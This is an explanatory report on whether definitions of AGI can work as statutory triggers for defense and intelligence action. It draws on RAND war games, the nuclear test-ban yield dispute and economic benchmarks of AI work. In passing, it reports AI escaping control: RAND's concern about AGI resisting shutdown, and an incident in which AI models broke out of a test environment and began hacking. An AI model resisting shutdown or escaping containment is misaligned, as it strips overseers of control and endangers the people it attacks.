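# Definitions of AGI as triggers for defense and intelligence action

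## What AGI means and why governments might act on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Almost everyone who uses the term would accept that definition, but they disagree about how many kinds of work it must cover, which people to compare it with, and how to measure its performance. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a similar definition and notes that sources differ. This disagreement becomes a practical problem when a government plans to act on AGI's arrival, because someone then has to decide whether it has arrived.

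People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which does one job. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than any human scientist, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists it with Deep Blue as a superhuman system that still falls short of AGI. Both systems lack breadth. Superintelligence is a level beyond AGI, at which AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. METR treats it as something that AGI could lead to.

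A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which is close to the wording in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computation used to train it, and lets the boundary move as the technology improves and as systems gain new tools and permissions. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a mathematics exam that researchers give to every new model. Somebody still has to decide which score, on which tasks, would amount to AGI.

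### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for technique of building things atom by atom. He set three conditions for what he called advanced artificial general intelligence. The systems must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

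Gubrud cared about whether machines could substitute for people, and did not require them to be conscious or modeled on the brain. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle. He reasoned roughly that the pace of arms production and military operations depends on people, who get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse orders. Machines that replaced them would carry out a state's orders for production and war without delay or resistance. If two roughly equal rivals both had such machines, whichever started building up first might gain a lead that the other could not close, so each would have a reason to move early. Gubrud worked this out mainly for self-replicating nanotechnology and then extended it to AI. He doubted that any country would ever get a decisive lead, but thought the fear of a rival getting one would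 be enough to start a race.

In the paper, Gubrud expected real AI systems to resemble people only roughly and to develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". The man who first defined AGI thus doubted that there would be a clear moment when machines matched humans, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use AGI as a signal. His arms control proposals did not depend on such a moment. He wanted states to open their territory to monitoring so that treaty partners could check that nobody was mass-producing weapons.

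The term spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He also acknowledges that the term is imperfect, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means. Legg and a co-author once collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

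A small research community grew up around the name. In Muehlhauser's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalls realizing at a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them for fear of their reputations. Yearly conferences followed from 2008. Goertzel kept them open to every approach because he wanted to separate the goal from any particular way of reaching it. That was sensible for a young field that needed members, but it also meant that nobody had to settle what would count as success, which a statute using the term would need to do.

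Companies then adopted the term. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind that year with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, gave a talk near San Francisco on approaches to building AGI. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter in 2018, and METR lists Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among the other developers that have said they intend to build it. *Beyond MAD?* (2018), by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, treats AGI as a race, which is close to how Gubrud first used the term.

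The definitions now in circulation fall into four families:

- Economic definitions ask whether AI can do most of the work that people get paid for, as OpenAI's charter does.
- Level schemes, of which Google DeepMind's is the best known, replace the single finish line with a ladder of grades.
- Definitions by cognitive breadth divide the human mind into abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and check a system against each.
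- Human-parity tests name a concrete trial, such as passing for a person in conversation, and count success as the mark of AGI.

### Triggers, and what one might set off

A trigger is a stated condition that, once met, starts a stated action by a stated body. For example, a hypothetical trigger might require the President to convene the National Security Council within 48 hours if the Director of National Intelligence finds that a foreign laboratory has built AGI. A condition usually contains a threshold, the point on some scale at which it counts as met. In this example, the threshold depends entirely on how "AGI" is defined.

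Many AI companies already set similar rules for themselves in safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these as typically a set of if-then commitments, under which the developer takes certain safety or security measures when a system reaches a predefined threshold. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a commentary in The Cairo Review, points out that OpenAI's framework has thresholds for cyber, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI that improves itself. Each threshold covers a particular ability. A company's framework binds only that company, whereas a government's trigger could apply much more widely, and the actions it might set off differ enormously in how much harm a mistake would do.

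Intelligence collection is the mildest of these actions. A government might order closer monitoring of a certain laboratory or country. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a single central AGI project include a geopolitics division, which would track adversaries' AI progress and keep response plans ready, including one for an adversary's development of AGI.

Governments also have production powers of the kind used in wartime. The main American one is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering title to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and handling of model weights, under an executive order since rescinded. An article published by both Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with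 the Act's core power to compel, which Congress designed for steel mills and tank factories. Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's chief, appears to have had that power in mind when he threatened to use the Act in a dispute over AI safety guardrails. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, also stresses that the Act contains many authorities besides the power to commandeer factories. A trigger that merely tells the president to "invoke the Defense Production Act" would therefore not specify which authority to use. It would also depend on Congress, which has repeatedly extended the Act, in one case only to September 2026.

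A government could also target the model itself. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A trigger might require a company to guard the weights against foreign spies or let the state take custody of them. The commentary in The Cairo Review treats Anthropic's Mythos model as a precedent for releases in which custody and coordination with government are part of the design, though it stops short of predicting full nationalization.

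Export controls would restrict who abroad can obtain chips or models. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing American laws and found the export regulations promising for oversight of frontier AI, along with the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. They also judged that a robust system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation, so a drafter could easily write a trigger for powers that no one yet has.

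The most drastic proposal is to sabotage a rival's AI project, whereas crisis talks would seek a deal with that rival. A false report of AGI would waste some analysts' time if it led to more intelligence collection, but it could start a war if it led to sabotage.

### Why security planners care

On March 25, 2025, Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at the research organization RAND, testified to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In his written statement, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he asked what the US government would do if a leading AI lab announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers, "at the touch of a ...". He worried that a workforce of that size could upset the balance between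 attack and defense in cyberspace.

The condition in the example is a single, quantified ability in one trade. Officials would have to check the company's claim, which might be hard, but they could do it without settling what AGI is.

Mitre's wider argument does use the word. He defined AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and drew on a paper with his RAND colleague Joel Predd to set out five problems that it would pose:

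- AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", for instance a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind.
- It might shift the balance of power more slowly, as militaries adopt it and old trade-offs change, such as the one between hiding forces and finding them.
- It might act as a "malicious mentor" that walks nonexperts through the making of dangerous weapons.
- It might become an actor in its own right, operating beyond human control and perhaps resisting attempts to turn it off.
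- The race to build it might cause instability, including preemptive moves by states that misread one another.

These five problems may not all call for the same alarm. A model could be a superb hacker, or a dangerously good tutor in virology, while remaining poor at much else. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, built ten exercises around the misuse of AI to make new biological threats, a danger that doesn't require a system that can also plan a battle. The slower shift in power depends on adoption. Mitre cited military history, which suggests that being able to adopt a new technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough first. If so, knowing when AGI arrives is of rather little use to planners. Instability may not require AGI at all. Mitre told the senators that perceived capabilities could matter as much as real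 ones, so an official declaration of AGI could itself frighten a rival into acting. According to a summary by NSI (2025), he also said in a talk that June that progress on one of the five problems can make another worse.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that governments should plan for AGI despite the uncertainty, because national security leaders seldom get to choose their crises. The September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an administration's plans. In each case, policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but had mostly failed to plan for their worst consequences. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an international workshop, also urges governments to prepare for a range of futures that includes AGI or superintelligence within five years. Congress has since directed the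 Pentagon to set up a steering committee that is to look at AGI.

This is a good argument for having contingency plans but a weaker one for tying them to AGI, for reasons that RAND's own researchers give. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, accept that the world does not fully agree on what AGI is, and expect US policy to take shape mostly through crises. In their exercises, players acting as the president's senior security advisers faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They most needed to know who was responsible, because they wanted to confront China if it was behind the attack but wanted its help if a runaway AI was. The key issues that the researchers drew from the sessions did not include whether that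 AI counted as AGI.

The definition mattered a great deal in another RAND exercise, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times and describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players first learned that China had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company crossed a performance threshold, claimed that this was AGI, and asked for direct government support. The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who believed that AGI would give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those most worried about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

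Across six role-play sessions, people with the same briefing recommended opposite actions, partly because they understood one word in it differently. The sessions cannot show which advice was right. A trigger is supposed to settle such matters before a crisis, in language that someone who did not help draft it could apply. Can any definition of AGI do that for defense or intelligence action, and if not, what should a drafter write instead?

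## What a trigger for government action has to do

An official deciding whether to take custody of a company's model needs a more precise definition of AGI than researchers do. The six tests below describe what that official would need from a trigger. They are this report's own synthesis. No government has adopted them, and another drafter might divide the requirements differently.

1. The condition must be *observable*. Somebody outside the developer has to be able to get evidence on whether it holds. If a company uses a model internally for months before releasing it, a trigger that relies on public information will fire months late, and one that relies on rumor may fire for nothing.
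2. It must be *agreed*, in the sense that people who want different policies would still read the same evidence the same way. Otherwise they will argue over the word in the middle of the crisis, as the players did in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise.
3. It must come *early enough* for the action to do some good. If officials could confirm the condition only from several years of employment statistics, they would be preparing for something that had already happened.
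4. It must be *tied to a specific danger or action*, so that meeting the condition is a reason to take this step and not some other. Without that link, a government may raise the alarm over a broad but harmless model and miss a narrow one that can break into power grids.
5. It must be *hard to game*. A company that wants government support has a reason to announce AGI, and a company that fears state control has a reason to deny it. Either could tune a model's test results without changing what the model can really do.
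6. It must be *decided by a named body*. If the text names nobody, each agency can wait for another to speak first, or two agencies can announce opposite findings.

It is hard for a trigger to meet all six requirements at once. A fixed public exam makes agreement easy, but developers can train their models for it. Evidence usually improves with time, so an early trigger will tend to rest on worse evidence. A drafter can be lenient when the action takes little effort and is reversible, such as calling a meeting, but a trigger for sabotaging a foreign data center should have to meet all six.

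### A threshold measured in kilotons

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons. The limit was a promise, not a trigger for action, but a government that suspected a violation still had to decide whether the other had exceeded it, as it would with a trigger. Even with a limit defined in physical units, the two governments could not settle for more than a decade whether the Soviet Union had exceeded it.

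The kiloton itself needed a more precise definition. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988), a report for the US Congress, explains that a kiloton originally meant the explosive power of 1,000 tons of TNT. Measurements of TNT's explosive energy vary, and there is more than one kind of ton, so Manhattan Project scientists fixed the kiloton at 10^12 calories. The Soviet Union used the same figure. Still, only the energy that a bomb releases promptly counts toward its yield, and there seemed to be no generally accepted, precise definition of "prompt".

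American analysts had no access to Soviet test sites, so they worked from seismic waves recorded more than 2,000 kilometers away. They first calculated a magnitude from the size of the waves, much as seismologists do for an earthquake. Then they corrected it for the geology of the test site and converted the result into a yield. For the conversion they needed explosions whose yields they already knew, and those were mostly American tests in Nevada, along with some French ones in the Sahara. The general formula was:

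M = A + B log Y + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants fitted to the known explosions. The bias correction allows for how well the rock at a given site transmits seismic waves. The US government classified its values for A and B, so outsiders could not repeat the official calculation.

Seismologists have since published constants for both countries' main sites. A later National Academies report gives M = 3.87 + 0.86 log Y for Nevada and M = 4.45 + 0.77 log Y for the Soviet site in East Kazakhstan. Suppose the Soviet Union sets off a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, which is legal. The magnitude is 4.45 + 0.77 × log 150, or 6.126. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to that magnitude without correction gets log Y = (6.126 − 3.87) / 0.86 = 2.623, which is a yield of about 420 kilotons and makes a legal test look like a gross violation.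 If the analyst first subtracts a bias correction of 0.2 from the magnitude, the estimate falls to about 245 kilotons. With a correction of 0.35, it falls to about 165.

The bias arises because the upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of the waves that analysts relied on most, while the colder rock under Kazakhstan absorbs less. As the Office of Technology Assessment recounts, panels of seismologists repeatedly advised the government to use a larger correction, and the government raised it several times over about a decade. Each increase lowered the official estimates of the size of past explosions.

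The Reagan administration nevertheless reported in 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987) attributed such charges to neglect of the geological difference. The Office of Technology Assessment was also unconvinced. It printed calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, made with a correction of 0.35, for the six largest East Kazakhstan tests between 1976 and 1986. The highest single estimate was 176 kilotons, but the average was close to 150. With a smaller correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above the limit, as did roughly the same number of American tests analyzed the same way.

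If a country repeatedly tests at exactly 150 kilotons, the limit set by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), about half of the yield estimates will come out higher, because every measurement has some error. The commonly quoted uncertainty at the time was a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might plausibly be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. *Testing the hypothesis of TTBT compliance*, a technical report from the early 1980s, therefore warns against inferring a violation merely because one or more estimates exceed the limit.

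More data from far away would not have fully solved the problem. In *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, Ringdal and Marshall (1989) compared 96 explosions at Shagan River, the part of the East Kazakhstan site where the largest tests took place. They found that its northeastern and southwestern areas differed by about 0.15 magnitude units, enough to change a yield estimate by half. To anchor their scale, they needed an explosion of known yield, and the open literature discussed only one, a 1965 blast that dug a reservoir. They calculated its yield as 111 kilotons from published figures for the crater and the depth of the bomb.

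The two governments eased the dispute in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and the wave's speed gave the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. The governments could then use an explosion measured on site to calibrate seismic estimates of others nearby. They negotiated a new verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Better measurement was only part of the reason, since quarrels inside the US government had also delayed ratification.

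The 150-kiloton limit did well on some of the six tests. It was hard to game, for example. A country can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but most experts did not think this was credible above about 10 kilotons. The treaty did less well on who decides, because the government that made an accusation also judged it. Its main failure was on agreed measurement, which the parties fixed by changing how they measured explosions while keeping the limit at 150 kilotons. The negotiators had also allowed for unintended breaches, since bombs do not always explode with the predicted force. A trigger that depends on a score would likewise need an agreed method, an allowance for error and someone to apply both. For AGI, the parties would first have to agree on what to measure.

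### Whether AGI is the wrong kind of condition

Some analysts think that looking for a better measure of AGI is a mistake. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan did not mention AGI, and *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), welcomed the omission. It calls AGI an arbitrary term that may matter to industry insiders but is irrelevant to the main questions of national policy, which it argues are about how people deploy and adopt AI.

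*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, makes the argument more fully. It begins with the atomic bomb, the milestone people often have in mind when they talk about a race to AGI. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and because its use had immediate effects on the war and then on world politics. Kapoor and Narayanan call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI because they argue that AGI would have neither property.

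The test ban dispute suggests that the contrast is a little too simple. Everyone knew that the Soviet Union was exploding bombs, but governments still argued about their yield. Whether a system is AGI seems closer to the question of yield, because generality comes in degrees. This makes AGI an even weaker trigger, because no obvious event would prompt governments to assess a system, and they have no standard unit like the kiloton for measuring its generality.

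Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people will not know AGI when they see it, and they cite the reaction to OpenAI's model o3, released in April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan guess that people disagreed because they had different kinds of work in mind, and the gap between a general ability and a useful product varies greatly from job to job. They also imagine a much more competent successor with the same design, which could beat any human at chess by downloading a chess program. It might well satisfy some definitions of AGI while failing badly at many real tasks.

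They then argue that no style of definition escapes the problem:

- OpenAI's definition concerns effects on the world, namely whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this potentially very useful, but they call it a category error to test for it in a laboratory, because the answer depends on what society lets AI do. However capable a system is, it cannot replace a medical researcher if nobody allows it to run large experiments on people.
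- Other definitions concern a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers have great difficulty observing these, and systems can pass behavioral tests without having the humanlike qualities that the tests were meant to reveal.
- Most definitions concern behavior and come down to benchmark scores, which encourage developers to build systems that beat the benchmark without necessarily being useful.

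Judged by the six tests, effects on the world show up too late, inner workings are hard to observe, and benchmark scores are easy to game.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that even if everyone agreed on a line, crossing it would change little at once, because AI has its effects as people adopt it, not when it becomes capable. Companies have to turn a model into products, train staff and reorganize work, and governments have to write rules. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. They add that knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly between countries, so the first to reach AGI would not keep a lasting lead, and the advantage would go to the country that used AI most widely. When they wrote, they judged that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in capability, but that China was well behind in cloud computing and workforce training.

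Kapoor and Narayanan base their treatment of catastrophic risk on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. Power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on the access and authority people give it. If people can keep withholding power from very capable systems, no level of capability marks the point at which humans lose control. This is probably the most disputed step in their essay, because it assumes that competing companies and governments will withhold power. Kapoor and Narayanan expect business incentives and regulation to ensure that they do.

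They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event" for policymakers or anyone else. They expect gradual change but allow one important exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI might speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates sharply. They doubt this will happen, but they admit that they could be wrong and think governments should have early warning. They argue that definitions of AGI don't provide this warning, because AGI could arrive long before or long after such a feedback loop.

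The essay's argument from slow adoption is weakest for military AI, which a footnote sets aside. Retraining a national workforce takes decades, but an intelligence agency with one very good hacking system may need only a small team and some targets. Some harm requires no adoption at all. In a later commentary for CNAS, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan discuss an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, in which AI models escaped an isolated test environment, got onto the internet without authorization and started hacking. The incident counts against the claim that effects always wait for adoption, because those models had not been rolled out across an economy. It also supports the claim that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, because officials did not need to decide whether the models were AGI before taking the incident seriously.

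Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a new research organization. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) groups people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. It places many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, among those who take only the technology seriously. Those who want to fit AI into existing professions and rules without changing them take only the obstacles seriously. The three take both seriously, a position they consider neglected. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will do more to set the pace of AI's effects.

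This is less of a retreat than it may seem to readers who know only the slogan "normal technology", because the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their view at length, already counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies. But the emphasis has shifted. Kapoor and colleagues now list progress toward recursive self-improvement first among the things they want to measure. They want early warning of that specific process, which is much closer to a capability threshold than to AGI. They plan to repeat their experiments as models improve. In the first, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues also report a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and long, open-ended ones. That gap is a problem for any trigger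 that relies on benchmarks, which mostly contain tasks with easily checked answers.

People who worry more about AGI have reached a similar view of how to measure it. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and security institutions met in the US Capitol to discuss the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports a persistent gap between the usual measures of AI progress and what matters for national security. A score on the law school entrance exam, for instance, is weak evidence of whether a model could help design a weapon. The participants preferred to define advanced AI by what it can do, and they thought the risks did not depend on a single milestone.

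The speakers defined AGI in different ways, and their definitions still need work. One described it as "millions of programmers limited not by their speed or ability, but solely by compute". Another spoke of "deception machines" that could keep governments and militaries confused with false information, and a third of a system that automates the process of automation. An intelligence agency would look for each of these in a different place and respond to each differently. The report suggests that agencies adopt thresholds such as the ability to automate significant portions of research and development, or to contribute meaningfully to military decisions. These thresholds are closer to real dangers than an exam score is, but they aren't ready for a statute either, because two honest officials could easily disagree about what "significant" and "meaningfully" mean.

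### What the replies defend

Lawyers may object that a trigger doesn't need a precise definition, since laws often rely on vague terms. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 commits its members to treat an "armed attack" on one of them as an attack on all, but doesn't define the phrase. The allies first invoked that clause after September 11, 2001, when the weapons were hijacked airliners, which the treaty's drafters are unlikely to have had in mind. A precise list of weapons would have served the allies worse. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act likewise requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" and lets the president judge what qualifies. On this view, if governments can go to war or freeze assets on the basis of such phrases, they should also be able to order an intelligence review on the basis of the word "AGI".

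This is a serious defense of AGI as a trigger. Vague clauses of this kind succeed partly because somebody has the authority to apply them and can fit the response to the case. A drafter could write both features into an AGI clause. But vague clauses also depend on clear examples. Everyone would call tanks crossing a border an armed attack, even if they disagree about a cyberattack. With AGI, people disagree even about systems they can try for themselves, as the reactions to o3 showed. A system that met every definition would be a clear example, but it would arrive after systems that met only some of them, so people would agree that the trigger had been met only when it was no longer early.

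A vague AGI clause could work where the response is mild and a named official has discretion, though the decision would depend mostly on the official's judgment, not on the term. The clause would be much harder to defend as a trigger for drastic action. Courts, allies and the rival government would all ask how the official knew that AGI had been reached, and the official could not answer by citing a definition too vague to settle the question.

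Chorev and Predd replied differently, arguing that governments can plan for AGI despite the uncertainty. The participants whose views the Federation of American Scientists reports also favored war games and contingency plans, in their case for misuse and loss of control. A scenario only has to be definite enough for officials to see what they lack, such as a secure way for companies to report incidents. But officials can rehearse a scenario without certifying that it has come true, so this reply doesn't defend AGI as a trigger, which has no effect until somebody certifies that its condition has been met.

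The most urgent objection to waiting for a precise definition is that the government may then act too late. CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes that no one knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but argues that policymakers should still take precautions against the worst outcomes. It raises the possibility that AGI could rapidly lead to superintelligence, perhaps before people notice. If acting too early wastes some money and acting too late cannot be undone, a government should accept a crude definition now rather than wait for a perfect one. The test ban offers some support for this, because its disputed threshold may well have been better than none. The United States and the Soviet Union considered themselves bound by the 150-kiloton limit throughout the years when they could not agree on how to measure yields, and the pattern of Soviet tests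 was consistent with compliance.

That precedent has limits, because bomb designers had a number to aim below, and an AI company has no comparable way to stay just short of AGI. The argument from urgency also seems to be a reason not to rely on a trigger. If the change could happen before anyone notices, a rule that takes effect only once someone notices is a poor safeguard, and governments should take precautions beforehand. Several measures in the Federation's report, such as building the government's own capacity to test models, need no trigger.

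Officials can put off a plan indefinitely, but a trigger can commit somebody to making a decision once a stated condition is met. A crude condition may be enough for that. For example, Congress could require the Director of National Intelligence to report within 30 days whenever a leading developer publicly claims to have built AGI. Officials could verify that the developer made the claim, and when, even if they didn't believe it. A company could set off the rule for publicity, which would lead to one unnecessary report, but a secret foreign program would never set it off. To cover that program, or to justify anything stronger than a report, the drafter would need a definition that officials could apply to the system itself.

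## Definitions by economic work

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not depend on a theory of intelligence, because a system qualifies by the work it can do, regardless of how it works internally. A legislator could easily copy the wording into a statute, but it would leave several questions open for the official who had to apply it.

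"Highly autonomous" concerns how much help a system needs from people. A system that writes an excellent report only after somebody finds the right files and explains the format is not very autonomous, but the charter doesn't specify how much help is too much. It also doesn't distinguish what a system can do from what it is allowed to do. A bank might require an employee to approve every payment an AI system prepares, even if the system never errs, and it is unclear whether that would make the system less autonomous. The plural "systems" also leaves unclear whether a collection of specialized products, such as one for tax returns and another for X-rays, could qualify together.

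"Outperform humans" needs a comparison group, which could be average workers, experienced professionals or the best in the field. It also seems to exclude ties, which can decide the result. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that professionals who compared work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with work by human experts preferred the model's 50 percent of the time and called a tie another 21 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 therefore matched or beat the experts in 71 percent of comparisons but outperformed them in only half, which is not "most". The charter also does not mention price, though many employers would accept slightly worse work at a hundredth of the cost.

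"Economically valuable work" presumably means paid work. That excludes raising one's own children but includes nursing and bricklaying, so a system without a body is at a disadvantage. The work of soldiers and intelligence analysts also counts, but it is a small part of the total.

Other definitions change these terms. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), defines AGI as AI "matching or exceeding humans at most economically useful cognitive work". This definition is easier to satisfy because AI only has to match humans, physical work is excluded and the wording doesn't mention autonomy. A "drop-in remote worker" is a system that a company could treat like a new employee who works from home, with an account, a manager and a vague first assignment. This definition also excludes physical work, but the system has to do the whole job,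 including finding out what the manager wants.

OpenAI has not kept to one wording for AGI. The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, which would measure sales more than ability. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that give AGI less weight than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). A statute that adopted "AGI as OpenAI defines it" would not have a stable meaning.

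### Most of what?

"Most" means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify half of what. Suppose that in a hypothetical country, cognitive work earns 60 percent of all wages and physical work earns 40 percent. A new system can do 70 percent of the cognitive work, measured by wages, and none of the physical work. It can then do most of the cognitive work, but only 42 percent (0.60 × 0.70) of all work.

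| What the drafter counts | The system's share | Is that "most"? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work, by wages | 70% | Yes |
| All work, by wages | 42% | No |
| Whole cognitive jobs, if every job includes some task the system cannot do | 0% | No |

Suppose a definition requires a system to do more than half of all work, measured by wages, and cognitive work earns 60 percent of wages. A purely cognitive system would then have to do more than 83 percent of cognitive work to pass (0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83). It could not pass in a country where cognitive work earned less than half of wages.

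The value of work also changes once AI can do it. Suppose people earn $100 million a year for some kind of cognitive work, and a system can take over $70 million of it for $7 million. Customers then pay $37 million in total. The system does most of the economically valuable work (70 percent) at the old prices, but only 19 percent at the new ones. A drafter can avoid this by fixing a list of work and its prices in a base year, much as statisticians do to measure inflation.

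Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, use a fixed list in this way for a measure that they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − (cost of the list using whichever is cheaper for each item, people or AI) / (cost of the list using people only)

In the example, autoflation is 1 − 37/100, or 63 percent. It rises as AI gets cheaper, while the system's share at current prices falls.

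### Three benchmarks of paid work

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark to test models on the kind of work its charter describes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a medical equipment manufacturer. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

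For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. In the first results, from 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9 percent for that model.

OpenAI has since moved away from this comparison. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a version of GDPval-AA, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis adapted from GDPval. According to Brand and Burnham, GDPval-AA uses an AI judge to compare models with one another and involves no human work. Its scores can rank models, but they cannot show that any model outperforms people. The launch tables for OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, contain no GDPval score at all.

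The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects include product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, which accounted for only 1.2 percent of the total price.

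Scores have since risen steeply. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model scored 41.3 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the three benchmarks, contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of computer-based work, most of them taken from projects that experts had carried out. Scripts do most of the grading, often applying a pass-or-fail check before they award any marks. For example, a program for a machine tool scores zero if it would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest of the program is. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's agent software Codex, fully passed 24.0 percent of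 the public tasks. It passed 38.1 percent of the easiest group and none of the hardest.

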